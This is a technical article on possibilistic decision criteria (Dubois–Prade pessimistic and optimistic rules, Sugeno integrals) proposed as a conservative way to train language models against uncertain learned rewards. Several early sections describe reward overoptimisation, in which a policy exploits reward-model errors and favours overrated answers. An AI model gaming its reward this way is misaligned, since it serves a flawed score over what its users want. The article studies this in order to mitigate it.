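# Possibilistic Decision Criteria for Conservative Reward Optimisation under Fuzzy Reward Uncertainty

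## Reward models, fuzzy ranges and possibility theory

Possibilistic decision criteria are rules for choosing between actions under uncertainty when the available information only ranks outcomes by how plausible and how satisfactory they are. They belong to possibility theory, a mathematics of incomplete information that grades how possible something is instead of how probable. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed a pessimistic rule that extends maximin, which judges an action by its worst outcome, and an optimistic rule that extends maximax, which judges an action by its best. *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory* (Dubois and Prade, 1995) gives axioms for the pessimistic rule and requires only that the plausibility scale be ordered.

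A cautious rule of this kind might be useful in reward optimisation. Many AI systems, including language models, learn by raising a score that a second, learned model assigns to their outputs. The score only approximates what people want, and experiments have found that raising it too far makes the outputs worse. No study seems to have applied the two rules directly to a language model's learned reward. The rules' properties are mathematically proven, but using the rules for this purpose would apply those results to a new case.

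### Training against a learned score

A reward model is a learned function that scores a system's outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. Most language models are trained with one during reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this process in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good human-written answers. Next, they show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit the reward model to the annotators' choices. They use pairs because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that score well.

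The fit usually rests on the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

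Training on the score alone tends to go wrong: as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood after fine-tuning. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, and p_ref(y | x) for the reference. (Papers on reinforcement learning usually write π for the policy, but possibility theory needs that letter.) The KL-regularised objective is to maximise, on average over prompts,

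expected r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] over answers drawn from p. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The best policy has a known closed form: p(y | x) is proportional to p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis from this form.

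This formula shows how much a reward error can distort the policy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, applies it to two outputs that the reference policy produces equally often. The best policy favours the higher-scoring one by a factor of exp(score difference/β), whether or not the difference in score reflects a real difference in quality. If the reward model overrates a poor answer and scores it two points above a good one, the policy gives the poor answer about 2.7 times as often as the good one when β = 2, and about 55 times as often when β = 0.5.

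Overoptimisation means raising the reward model's score until true quality stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in experiments that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises. They used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judges, and found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the gold score. A large part of the reason is that a search for high scores finds both good answers and overrated ones, and the reward model's scores do not distinguish between them.

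*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with three actions. The action with the lowest true reward also has the least reliable estimate, which happens to come out highest. A policy that relies on the estimates alone therefore concentrates on the worst action. In a simulation with 1,000 draws of the estimates, such a policy had a 39% chance of doing worse than the uniform policy it started from.

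### Four states of knowledge about one reward

The reliability of each estimate mattered in that example, but a bare score doesn't show it. Suppose an answer's true quality lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 10. A developer might know any of the following about that quality.

| State of knowledge | Example | Could the reward be below 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Point score | 7 | No |
| Probability distribution | Normal, mean 7, standard deviation 1 | Yes, with probability of about 2% |
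| Plain interval | Somewhere from 4 to 8 | Yes; nothing more to add |
| Fuzzy range | 7 is most plausible; plausibility falls evenly to 0 at 4 and at 8 | Yes, to degree 1/3 |

Standard reward models output point scores. Hahami and colleagues argue for replacing these with a full probability distribution over the reward, and conservative training methods that use such distributions already exist. A distribution also requires the most information from the developer, because it assigns a definite probability to every statement about the reward, including those for which the developer has no evidence. A plain interval requires much less, but the developer must choose between a wide interval that is safe but uninformative and a narrow one that may be wrong. A fuzzy range lets the developer keep both intervals, and all those between them, with a different degree of confidence attached to each.

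### Possibility, necessity and level cuts

The economist G. L. S. Shackle first developed a calculus of this sort, based on how surprising an event would be. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, independently arrived at graded possibility in the late 1970s while modelling vague statements such as "John is tall". Dubois and Prade developed the idea into a theory with two linked measures.

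The definitions are short. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, start from a set of mutually exclusive alternatives, one of which is the true one. A possibility distribution π gives each alternative a degree from 0 (excluded) to 1 (fully possible). At least one alternative must have degree 1, a condition called normalisation, and several may have it at once. For any set A of alternatives,

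- the possibility Π(A) is the highest degree of any alternative in A;
- the necessity N(A) is 1 − Π(not A).

Possibility measures how consistent an event A is with the available information, and necessity measures how far that information implies A. The necessity of A is therefore the degree to which its opposite is impossible.

Suppose the reward of an answer is low, medium or high, with π(low) = 0.3, π(medium) = 1 and π(high) = 0.6. The possibility that the reward is low or high is max(0.3, 0.6) = 0.6. Adding the degrees, as one would with probabilities, would give 0.9 for "low or high" and 1.6 for "medium or high", which is above the maximum degree of 1. The general rule, Π(A ∪ B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)), is called maxitivity and replaces the additivity of probability theory. Martin, Singer and Williams (2025), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression*,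 sum up the difference as replacing integration with optimisation.

Possibility theory has no matching rule for intersections, although critics have sometimes attributed one to it. "Low or high" has possibility 0.6 and "low or medium" has possibility 1, but their overlap, "low", has only 0.3. In general, Π(A ∩ B) is at most the smaller of Π(A) and Π(B). *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) makes this point against the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman. Necessity does have an exact rule for intersections: N(A ∩ B) = min(N(A), N(B)).

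In the same example, N(medium or high) = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, N(medium) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and N(high) = 0. So a high reward is possible to degree 0.6 but not at all certain. Probability theory uses one number for both possibility and certainty, and the probability of an event determines that of its opposite. Possibility and necessity can differ, but they are not independent. Dubois and Prade point out in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* that an event must be fully possible before it can be even slightly certain.

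The level cut of π at α is the set of alternatives with degree α or more. The cut at 1 is {medium}, the cut at 0.6 is {medium, high} and the cut at 0.3 contains all three alternatives. Each cut lies inside the next. For the fuzzy range in the table, the cut at α is the interval from 4 + 3α to 8 − α. This is the single point 7 when α = 1, the interval from 5.5 to 7.5 when α = 0.5, and nearly the whole of 4 to 8 when α is close to 0. The interval from 5.5 to 7.5 has necessity 0.5. A fuzzy range and its family of nested intervals contain the same information.

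The meaning of the degrees depends on the scale. On an ordinal scale, 0.6 marks a position between 0.3 and 1, and any relabelling that keeps the order and the two end points would work equally well. The two decision criteria need only an ordinal scale, provided that plausibility and satisfaction share it. On a numerical scale, Dubois and Prade can treat Π and N as upper and lower bounds on probability, N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A). π then represents all the probability distributions within these bounds. The probability of a high reward could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and the probability of a medium or high reward would be at least 0.7. The gaps between levels also give the cuts weights of 0.4 for {medium}, 0.3 for {medium, high} and 0.3 for the set of all three values. Each weight is the probability of knowing only that the true value lies in that set.

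With complete knowledge, one value has degree 1 and the rest have 0, which is a point score. Under total ignorance, every value has degree 1, so every event that could happen is fully possible, and the only certainty is that one of the values is the true one. A plain interval, with degree 1 inside and 0 outside, lies between these extremes.

Martin and colleagues stress that no single probability distribution can express total ignorance. The usual candidate is the uniform distribution, but if a reward can be low, medium or high, it gives odds of two to one against a high reward, which is a definite opinion. The probabilities also depend on the scale used to measure the reward. If a reward between 0 and 1 is uniformly distributed, it has probability 1/2 of lying below 1/2. If its square is uniformly distributed instead, that probability is 1/4. A possibility distribution equal to 1 everywhere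 stays the same under any such change of scale.

### Reward functions as states

A possibilistic decision problem has states, outcomes and decisions. In *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (Giang and Shenoy, 2013), one state is the true one, π grades how possible each state is, and a decision assigns an outcome to every state. In reward optimisation, the developer does not know the reward function, so the natural choice is to make each state a candidate function R that scores every action, with plausibility π(R).

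Inverse reinforcement learning treats the whole reward function as unknown and tries to recover it from observed behaviour. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central difficulty as ambiguity, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with the feasible set of all reward functions that fit the demonstrations. This set corresponds to a possibility distribution that assigns degree 1 to every function in the set and 0 to all others.

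GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) instead put a probability distribution over reward functions in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. Their objective draws several answers from the policy, takes the reward of the best one under each reward function and averages those rewards. They proved that when the functions are equally probable and each rewards a different single answer, the best policy gives each of those answers with equal probability. They aim for variety rather than caution, but they also treat the reward function as uncertain.

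Replacing the probabilities with degrees π(R) is an application of possibility theory, and the rest follows from standard definitions. The fuzzy range of action a is

π_a(r) = sup{π(R) : R(a) = r}.

In words, a reward of r for action a is as plausible as the most plausible reward function that gives a that reward. Giang and Shenoy use the same formula to carry plausibility from states to outcomes. Consider three candidate functions and two actions:

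| Reward function | π(R) | Reward of a | Reward of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| R₂ | 0.7 | 3 | 2 |
| R₃ | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |

Action a has reward 6 to degree 1 and reward 3 to degree max(0.7, 0.4) = 0.7. Action b has reward 5 to degree 1, reward 2 to degree 0.7 and reward 1 to degree 0.4.

Giving each action a separate range discards how the errors of different actions are related. Action a beats action b under all three functions, but the ranges don't show this because they overlap. Given only the ranges, the least committal assumption is that any pair of rewards is as possible as the less possible of the two. The pair "a gets 3, b gets 5" then has degree min(0.7, 1) = 0.7, although no candidate function produces it. The theory cannot recover the lost information because, as Giang and Shenoy put it, a decision is worth exactly what its induced distribution is worth.

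The loss can be large in practice. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. For reasoning prompts, the variance of a good answer's score averaged 4.71, a spread of roughly two points either way, while the variance of the difference between the good answer and a bad one averaged 0.09. If the errors on the two answers had been independent and similar in size, the variance of the difference would have been about 9.4. The models therefore differed mainly in the overall level of their scores and very little in the gap between the two answers. For chat prompts the figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so the gap itself varied more. Ten models trained on the same data can share a mistake, so their agreement does not prove that they are right.

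Part of the problem is that a reward learned from comparisons has an arbitrary level. One remedy is to set the level before forming the ranges, for instance by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. With b as the reference, action a in the table has reward 1 to degree 1 and reward 2 to degree 0.4, so its advantage over b is clear again. This fixes comparisons with the reference answer, but the errors of two other answers can still vary together, and their separate ranges will not show this.

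### Ignorance and randomness

A reward can be hard to predict because there is too little evidence about it or because it varies from case to case. Possibility theory is meant for uncertainty caused by too little evidence. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, describe it as a dedicated representation of such uncertainty. Baaj and Marquis (2026), in *Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data*, recommend it where uncertainty comes more from partial ignorance than from randomness, which makes a single probability distribution too restrictive.

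Human disagreement is the obvious source of randomness in a reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) presents a reward model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, using the standard deviation to capture how much people's preferences vary. If a thousand annotators split evenly over a joke, the developer knows a lot about how people judge it, and another thousand annotators would not remove the split. The developer knows very little about an answer unlike anything in the training data, but a few dozen annotations could change that. The same wide bell curve can describe both cases, so a method given only the curve will treat them alike.

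When the states are reward functions, variation between people goes inside R, where R(a) is the average reward of a across the population, supposing R is the correct account of what people want. Ignorance about which account is correct goes into π(R). The same approach also works for a policy that picks its answers at random, as language models do. Under any one reward function, the policy has an ordinary expected reward, the sum of p(y | x) · R(x, y) over the possible answers. Applying the supremum formula to those expected rewards gives the fuzzy range of the whole policy.

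## The pessimistic and optimistic criteria and how to compute them

A fuzzy range describes what a developer knows about the reward of one action. To choose between actions, the developer must compare their ranges. The pessimistic and optimistic criteria each turn a range into a single value, and the developer picks the action with the highest value.

Both criteria need a satisfaction degree u(x) for every outcome x, from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (ideal). When the outcomes are rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest choice is the reward itself, so that u(r) = r. If π(x) is the possibility of outcome x under the action, then

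U_pes = min over x of max(u(x), 1 − π(x)),

U_opt = max over x of min(u(x), π(x)).

In U_pes, the term 1 − π(x) is the degree to which outcome x is impossible. Each outcome counts as its satisfaction or its degree of impossibility, whichever is higher. An outcome with satisfaction 0.1 counts as 0.1 if it is fully possible, but as 0.7 if its possibility is only 0.3. An excluded outcome counts as 1, so it can never lower the result. U_pes is the lowest of these values.

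U_opt caps each outcome's satisfaction at that outcome's possibility, so an outcome with satisfaction 0.9 and possibility 0.3 counts as 0.3. U_opt is the highest of these capped values.

Each formula compares a plausibility with a satisfaction, so the two must share one scale. Perny (2013) points out that expected utility also relies on this assumption, called commensurateness.

### Origins

The maximin rule is named after the statistician Abraham Wald, who set it out in his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. The possibilistic criteria take into account how plausible the outcomes are, which maximin and maximax do not.

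In *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes*, Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2018) credit Ronald Yager with the optimistic criterion and Thomas Whalen with the pessimistic one. Yager's paper, "Possibilistic decision making", appeared in 1979. In *Decisionmaking under uncertainty with various assumptions about available information*, Whalen (1984) surveyed six methods of choosing between actions and applied each to the same example. The methods differ mainly in how much the decision-maker is assumed to know about the likelihood of each state and the utility of each outcome.

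In 1995 Dubois and Prade proposed an axiomatic theory modelled on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived a utility function from preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Dubois and Prade replaced the lotteries with possibility distributions. Their criterion needs only three operations on the scale: maximum, minimum and order reversal (written as 1 − π in the formulas above). Zapico (2003), in *On Axiomatic Foundations for Qualitative Decision Theory*, extended the theory to scales on which some degrees are not comparable and to partly inconsistent information.

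### Three actions

Suppose a language model can give one of three answers. Answer A is ordinary. Answer B is unusual and probably excellent, but it may be exploiting an error in the reward model. Answer C is a stock reply whose quality the developer knows exactly.

| Answer | Possible rewards, with their possibility | U_pes | U_opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (1), 0.4 (0.4), 0.8 (0.4) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
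| B | 1 (1), 0.8 (1), 0.2 (0.6), 0 (0.2) | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 (1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For answer B, the pessimistic calculation gives these four figures:

- reward 1: max(1, 0) = 1
- reward 0.8: max(0.8, 0) = 0.8
- reward 0.2: max(0.2, 0.4) = 0.4
- reward 0: max(0, 0.8) = 0.8

The lowest value is 0.4, which comes from the reward of 0.2. The reward of 0 is worse but much less plausible, so it counts as 0.8. The optimistic value of B is 1 because an ideal reward is fully possible.

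For answer A, the three pessimistic figures are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, so U_pes is 0.6. The optimistic figures are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so U_opt is also 0.6. The pessimistic criterion therefore selects A, and the optimistic criterion selects B. The pessimistic criterion ranks B and C equally. Amgoud and Prade (2012), in *Using arguments for making decisions*, mention that the optimistic value can break such ties, which here would put B ahead of C.

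Only the order of the numbers in this example matters. The pessimist would still choose A if a developer replaced the six levels 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with six verbal grades, from "none" to "complete", and reversed the order by swapping top with bottom, second with fifth, and third with fourth.

The criteria also work directly on candidate reward functions, without first forming a fuzzy range. Action a in the earlier example had reward 6 under a function with possibility 1, and reward 3 under two functions with possibilities 0.7 and 0.4. Dividing the rewards by 10 gives adjusted figures of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three functions, and a pessimistic value of 0.3. The fuzzy range merges the last two functions into "reward 0.3, possibility 0.7" and gives the same value. The two methods always agree because, among functions that give an action the same reward, the most plausible one has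 the lowest floor and therefore the lowest adjusted figure. The information lost by forming separate ranges therefore doesn't affect either criterion's value for any single action.

### Certainty and possibility of a good outcome

The two formulas are the necessity and the possibility that the outcome is satisfactory. This event is fuzzy, meaning that each outcome x belongs to it to degree u(x).

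To find the possibility of a fuzzy event, we take the smaller of each outcome's possibility and its degree of membership in the event, then take the maximum over all outcomes. For the event that the outcome is satisfactory, the degree of membership is u(x) and the possibility is π(x), so the result is the maximum of min(u(x), π(x)), which is U_opt.

Necessity is again 1 minus the possibility of the opposite. An outcome is unsatisfactory to degree 1 − u(x), so the necessity is

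1 − max over x of min(1 − u(x), π(x)) = min over x of max(u(x), 1 − π(x)) = U_pes.

The middle step holds because subtracting from 1 reverses the order, which turns each maximum into a minimum and vice versa. If every outcome is wholly satisfactory or wholly unsatisfactory, the two formulas reduce to the ordinary N and Π.

It is thus fully possible that answer B is satisfactory, but certain only to degree 0.4. Answer A is satisfactory with possibility 0.6 and certainty 0.6. An ordinary event cannot have this pair of degrees, because it must have possibility 1 to have any certainty above 0. Fuzzy events satisfy a weaker relation, U_pes ≤ U_opt. This holds because at least one outcome x₀ has possibility 1. Its adjusted figure is u(x₀) in both formulas, so U_pes ≤ u(x₀) ≤ U_opt.

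A developer could use U_pes as the effective reward, the number that replaces the uncertain reward in the training objective. By the inequality above, an action's effective reward would then never exceed its most plausible reward. This bound is a theorem, but whether training on such a reward would reduce overoptimisation is an empirical question.

### Which outcomes count

Writers often gloss the pessimistic criterion as judging an action by its worst case. For answer B that would give 0 instead of 0.4. A more accurate description comes from asking when U_pes reaches a given threshold λ:

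1. A minimum is at least λ exactly when every term is. So U_pes ≥ λ exactly when max(u(x), 1 − π(x)) ≥ λ for every outcome x.
2. A maximum of two numbers is at least λ exactly when one of them is. So every outcome must have either u(x) ≥ λ or π(x) ≤ 1 − λ.
3. Equivalently, every outcome with possibility above 1 − λ must have satisfaction of at least λ.

The threshold λ sets both the required level of satisfaction and which outcomes must reach it. For an action to reach a value of 0.3, only outcomes with possibility above 0.7 must have satisfaction of at least 0.3. For it to reach 0.9, every outcome with possibility above 0.1 must have satisfaction of at least 0.9. Answer B meets the condition at λ = 0.4, where only the rewards 1 and 0.8 have possibility above 0.6. It fails at any higher threshold because the reward of 0.2 must then meet the threshold too.

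Amgoud and Prade make a similar correction. They explain that the criterion relies on the worst plausible consequences and neglects extremely unusual ones, and that what counts as highly plausible varies with the decision.

Under total ignorance every outcome has possibility 1, so every floor is 0 and U_pes is the plain minimum, as in Wald's rule. The two can differ whenever some outcome x₀ has possibility below 1. For example, if x₀ has satisfaction 0 and all other outcomes have satisfaction 1, the plain minimum is 0 but U_pes is 1 − π(x₀), which is greater than 0. With a plain interval, U_pes is the minimum within the interval, and outcomes outside it have no effect. Wald's rule gives answers A, B and C the values 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so it ties A with C and puts B last, whereas the pessimistic criterion puts A first and ties B with C.

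The optimistic criterion has a simpler threshold condition. U_opt is at least λ exactly when some outcome has both satisfaction and possibility of at least λ.

Amgoud and Prade illustrate both attitudes with the choice of whether to take an umbrella under a cloudy sky. Staying dry is the more important goal, and not having to carry anything is the lesser one. Suppose the lesser goal has priority 0.4 and the clouds make rain certain to degree 0.3. Taking the umbrella fails only the lesser goal, so its satisfaction is 0.6 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has satisfaction 0 if it rains, which is fully possible, and 1 if it doesn't, which has possibility 0.7. Leaving it therefore has a pessimistic value of 0 and an optimistic value of 0.7. Taking it has value 0.6 under both criteria, so the pessimist takes the umbrella and the optimist leaves it. If rain were certain to degree 0.5,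 the optimistic value of leaving it would fall to 0.5 and the optimist would take it too.

Making rain less certain would not change the pessimist's choice. As long as rain remains fully possible, its floor is 0, so leaving the umbrella has a pessimistic value of 0. The choice could change only if there were enough evidence of dry weather to make rain less than fully possible.

The threshold reading also makes a low value easy to explain. *New directions in ordinal evaluation* (Couceiro, Dubois and colleagues, 2019) describes "elimination rules" for a wider family of criteria. In the pessimistic case, a single outcome with possibility of at least 1 − θ and satisfaction of at most θ proves that U_pes is at most θ. For answer B, the reward of 0.2 with possibility 0.6 proves that U_pes is at most 0.4. In reward optimisation, one sufficiently plausible reward function that gives an answer a low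 score would limit its pessimistic value in the same way. Showing that the value is high takes more work, because every sufficiently plausible reward function must give the answer a good score.

### Triangular ranges

Developers may find it easier to describe a reward with three numbers than with a full list of outcomes. In a triangular range (a, b, c), with 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ 1, b is the most plausible reward. Possibility changes linearly, rising from 0 at a to 1 at b, then falling to 0 at c. Satisfaction equals the reward.

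The level cut at α is the interval from a + α(b − a) to c − α(c − b). By the threshold reading, U_pes ≥ λ exactly when the lower end of the cut at 1 − λ is at least λ:

a + (1 − λ)(b − a) ≥ λ.

The left side simplifies to b − λ(b − a), so the condition becomes b ≥ λ(1 + b − a). The largest λ that satisfies it is

U_pes = b / (1 + b − a).

For the optimist, the upper end of the cut at λ must be at least λ, so c − λ(c − b) ≥ λ and

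U_opt = c / (1 + c − b).

For the range (0.3, 0.9, 1), U_pes is 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625 and U_opt is 1/1.1, or about 0.909. U_pes is the lower end of the cut at 0.4375, and U_opt is the upper end of the cut at about 0.909.

| Range (a, b, c) | U_pes | U_opt |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.9, 1) | 0.5625 | 0.909 |
| (0.3, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.5625 | 0.900 |
| (0, 0.9, 1) | 0.474 | 0.909 |
| (0.55, 0.6, 0.65) | 0.571 | 0.619 |
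| (0.4, 0.7, 0.8) | 0.538 | 0.727 |

The last row is the earlier example of an answer whose quality lies between 4 and 8 out of 10 and is most plausibly 7. Its pessimistic value corresponds to 5.4 out of 10 and its optimistic value to 7.3.

U_pes does not depend on the upper end c, so the first two ranges have the same pessimistic value, although the first allows rewards up to 1 and the second only up to 0.9. An action gains nothing from the possibility that its true reward is higher than the most plausible one. This is useful if a search for high scores tends to find overrated answers, since only a higher a or b can raise the effective reward. Similarly, U_opt does not depend on the lower end a, so the first and third ranges have the same optimistic value.

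The pessimistic criterion can rank a narrow range above one with a much higher most plausible reward. For example, it ranks (0.55, 0.6, 0.65) slightly above (0.3, 0.9, 1). But the penalty for a low a is limited. When a = 0, the formula becomes b/(1 + b), which reaches 0.5 if b = 1, whereas Wald's rule would treat any range that extends almost to 0 as almost worthless.

The same argument covers ranges with a flat top, where every reward from b₁ to b₂ is fully possible. The pessimistic value is then b₁/(1 + b₁ − a) and the optimistic value is c/(1 + c − b₂). For a plain interval, b₁ = a and b₂ = c, so the values are a and c. Total ignorance about a reward between 0 and 1 gives a pessimistic value of 0 and an optimistic value of 1.

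These formulas are exact, but they require more than an ordinal scale, because the straight sides of the triangle depend on distances between rewards and between degrees of possibility. An ordinal scale does not define distances. A developer who can only rank the degrees would have to use a finite list of levels, as in the example of the three answers.

### The Sugeno integral

Both criteria are special cases of the Sugeno integral, which Michio Sugeno introduced in his work on fuzzy measures. It starts from a capacity μ, a function that gives every set of outcomes a weight between 0 and 1. The empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding outcomes to a set never reduces its weight. Probability, possibility and necessity are all capacities. The Sugeno integral of u is

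S_μ(u) = max over λ of min(λ, μ(u ≥ λ)),

where μ(u ≥ λ) is the weight of the set of outcomes with satisfaction of at least λ. As λ rises, this weight falls or stays the same, and the integral marks the level where the two meet. The h-index for scientists has the same structure: a researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each, but not 21 with at least 21.

An expected value is the sum of satisfactions, each multiplied by its probability. In *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013) describe the Sugeno integral as its qualitative counterpart, with minimum in place of multiplication and maximum in place of addition. They state that the integral equals U_pes when the capacity is N and U_opt when the capacity is Π.

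The threshold reading provides a short proof for the pessimistic case. U_pes ≥ λ exactly when every outcome with satisfaction below λ has possibility of at most 1 − λ. That is the same as Π(u < λ) ≤ 1 − λ, or N(u ≥ λ) ≥ λ. The pessimistic value is thus the highest level that the outcome reaches with a certainty of at least that level. Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2012), in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, define both criteria in this form. For answer B it gives:

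| Level λ | N(u ≥ λ) | Smaller of λ and N | Π(u ≥ λ) | Smaller of λ and Π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The highest entries in the third and fifth columns are 0.4 and 1, as before.

The Sugeno integral is also a median. For n outcomes, Couceiro and colleagues take the median of the n satisfaction degrees and the weights of n − 1 sets: the best outcome, the best two, and so on up to the best n − 1. For answer B with N as the capacity, the satisfactions are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and the weights are 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The sorted list is 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1, so the median is 0.4. With Π as the capacity, all three weights are 1 and the median is 1. This is not the median reward, because the list mixes rewards with degrees of certainty. B's pessimistic value of 0.4 is the degree of certainty that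 the reward will be at least 0.8, and is not itself one of B's possible rewards.

The median is easiest to follow when there are only two outcomes. Dubois and colleagues give the example of a driver choosing a route to a meeting, who will have a small delay if the road is clear and a huge one if there is a traffic jam. If the small delay has satisfaction 0.8 and the huge one 0.2, the value of the route is the median of 0.8, 0.2 and the driver's confidence that the road is clear. When that confidence is 0.9, the value is 0.8, as though the road were certain to be clear. When it is 0, the value is 0.2, as though a jam were certain. When it is 0.5, the value is also 0.5, so it equals the driver's confidence rather than the satisfaction of either outcome.

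Dubois and colleagues also proved that clipping every reward at t makes the integral the smaller of t and its old value, so clipping has no effect unless t is below the old value. Clipping answer B's rewards at 0.5 leaves its pessimistic value at 0.4 but reduces its optimistic value from 1 to 0.5. By contrast, clipping would generally reduce an expected value, because every high reward contributes to an average.

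Computing either criterion takes little computation. A general capacity on n outcomes has 2ⁿ weights, or 1,024 for ten outcomes, but Couceiro and colleagues note that sorting the outcomes reduces the expression to linear size. The pessimistic and optimistic formulas don't require sorting, since one pass through the outcomes is enough. The formulas also don't amplify errors in their inputs. If every satisfaction and possibility is within 0.05 of its correct value, so is the result, because neither a maximum nor a minimum can change by more than the largest change in the numbers it compares.

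The Sugeno integral is also defined for an ordinary probability distribution P. If P is compatible with a numerical fuzzy range, then N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every event A. A larger capacity never gives a smaller integral, so the Sugeno integral for such a P lies between U_pes and U_opt.

The expected reward need not lie between the pessimistic and optimistic values. For example, a reward uniformly distributed between 0.9 and 1 is compatible with the range (0.3, 0.9, 1), but its mean of 0.95 is above the optimistic value of 0.909. The optimistic criterion counts each reward only up to its possibility, and rewards above 0.909 have possibilities below 0.909. The Sugeno integral of the same distribution equals the optimistic value.

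## How the criteria trade gain against risk, and the axioms behind them

The pessimistic criterion ranked the ordinary answer A, with a value of 0.6, above the unusual answer B, with a value of 0.4, because B's bad reward of 0.2 had possibility 0.6. If new evidence made that reward less possible, B's value would rise one level at a time, but a better best case would not change it. Both properties follow from a few axioms about preference, so a designer who accepts the axioms must also accept these properties.

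### Evidence against a bad outcome

In this table only the possibility of B's reward of 0.2 changes.

| Possibility of the reward 0.2 | U_pes(B) | B against A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | loses |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | loses |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | loses |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | ties |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | wins |
| 0 | 0.8 | wins |

In the table, B's value changes only while the possibility of the bad reward is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 or above, the bad reward counts as 0.2, its actual satisfaction, and the value stays there. At 0.2 or below, B's other rewards keep the value at 0.8. An expected value would change a little with every change in probability.

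In general, an action beats a rival of value v exactly when every outcome with satisfaction v or less has possibility below 1 − v. The pessimistic criterion therefore sets a stricter limit on the possibility of bad outcomes when the rival is better. For B to beat A, whose value is 0.6, B's bad rewards must have possibility below 0.4, but against a rival of value 0.2 the limit would be 0.8.

The size of the loss matters little. At possibility 0.6, B's bad reward counts as 0.4 whether it is 0.4, 0.2 or 0. At possibility 0.2, a disaster and a mild disappointment both count as 0.8, although an expected value would give the disaster more weight. Because the formula gives no extra weight to more severe losses, a developer who fears a particular disaster must keep its possibility high until there is strong evidence against it.

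### Good outcomes cannot compensate

As long as the reward of 0.2 has possibility 0.6, B's pessimistic value cannot exceed 0.4. It would still be 0.4 if B's reward of 0.8 rose to the ideal of 1. By contrast, a chooser who maximises expected reward would value a 90% chance of an ideal reward and a 10% chance of 0.2 at 0.92, and would take that gamble over a sure 0.6. Dubois and colleagues call their approach non-compensatory because it does not average rewards in this way.

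The optimistic criterion has the opposite weakness. As long as B's ideal reward stayed fully possible, its optimistic value would remain 1 even if all its other rewards fell to 0.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate their result about clipped rewards with a seaside lottery. A player can win a trip to the seaside or get nothing. The organisers then replace the prize with a trip to the mountains, which the player likes less. Suppose the player's satisfaction is 1 for the seaside, 0.6 for the mountains and 0 for nothing.

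| Confidence of winning | Seaside lottery | Mountain lottery | Expected value, seaside | Expected value, mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

The second and third columns apply the Sugeno integral, and the last two treat the same confidence as a probability. Under the Sugeno integral, a player with little confidence of winning doesn't mind the change of prize, and a confident player values the mountain lottery at 0.6, the same as the mountain trip itself, as though the win were certain. The expected-value player minds the change at either level of confidence and always values the lottery below the trip.

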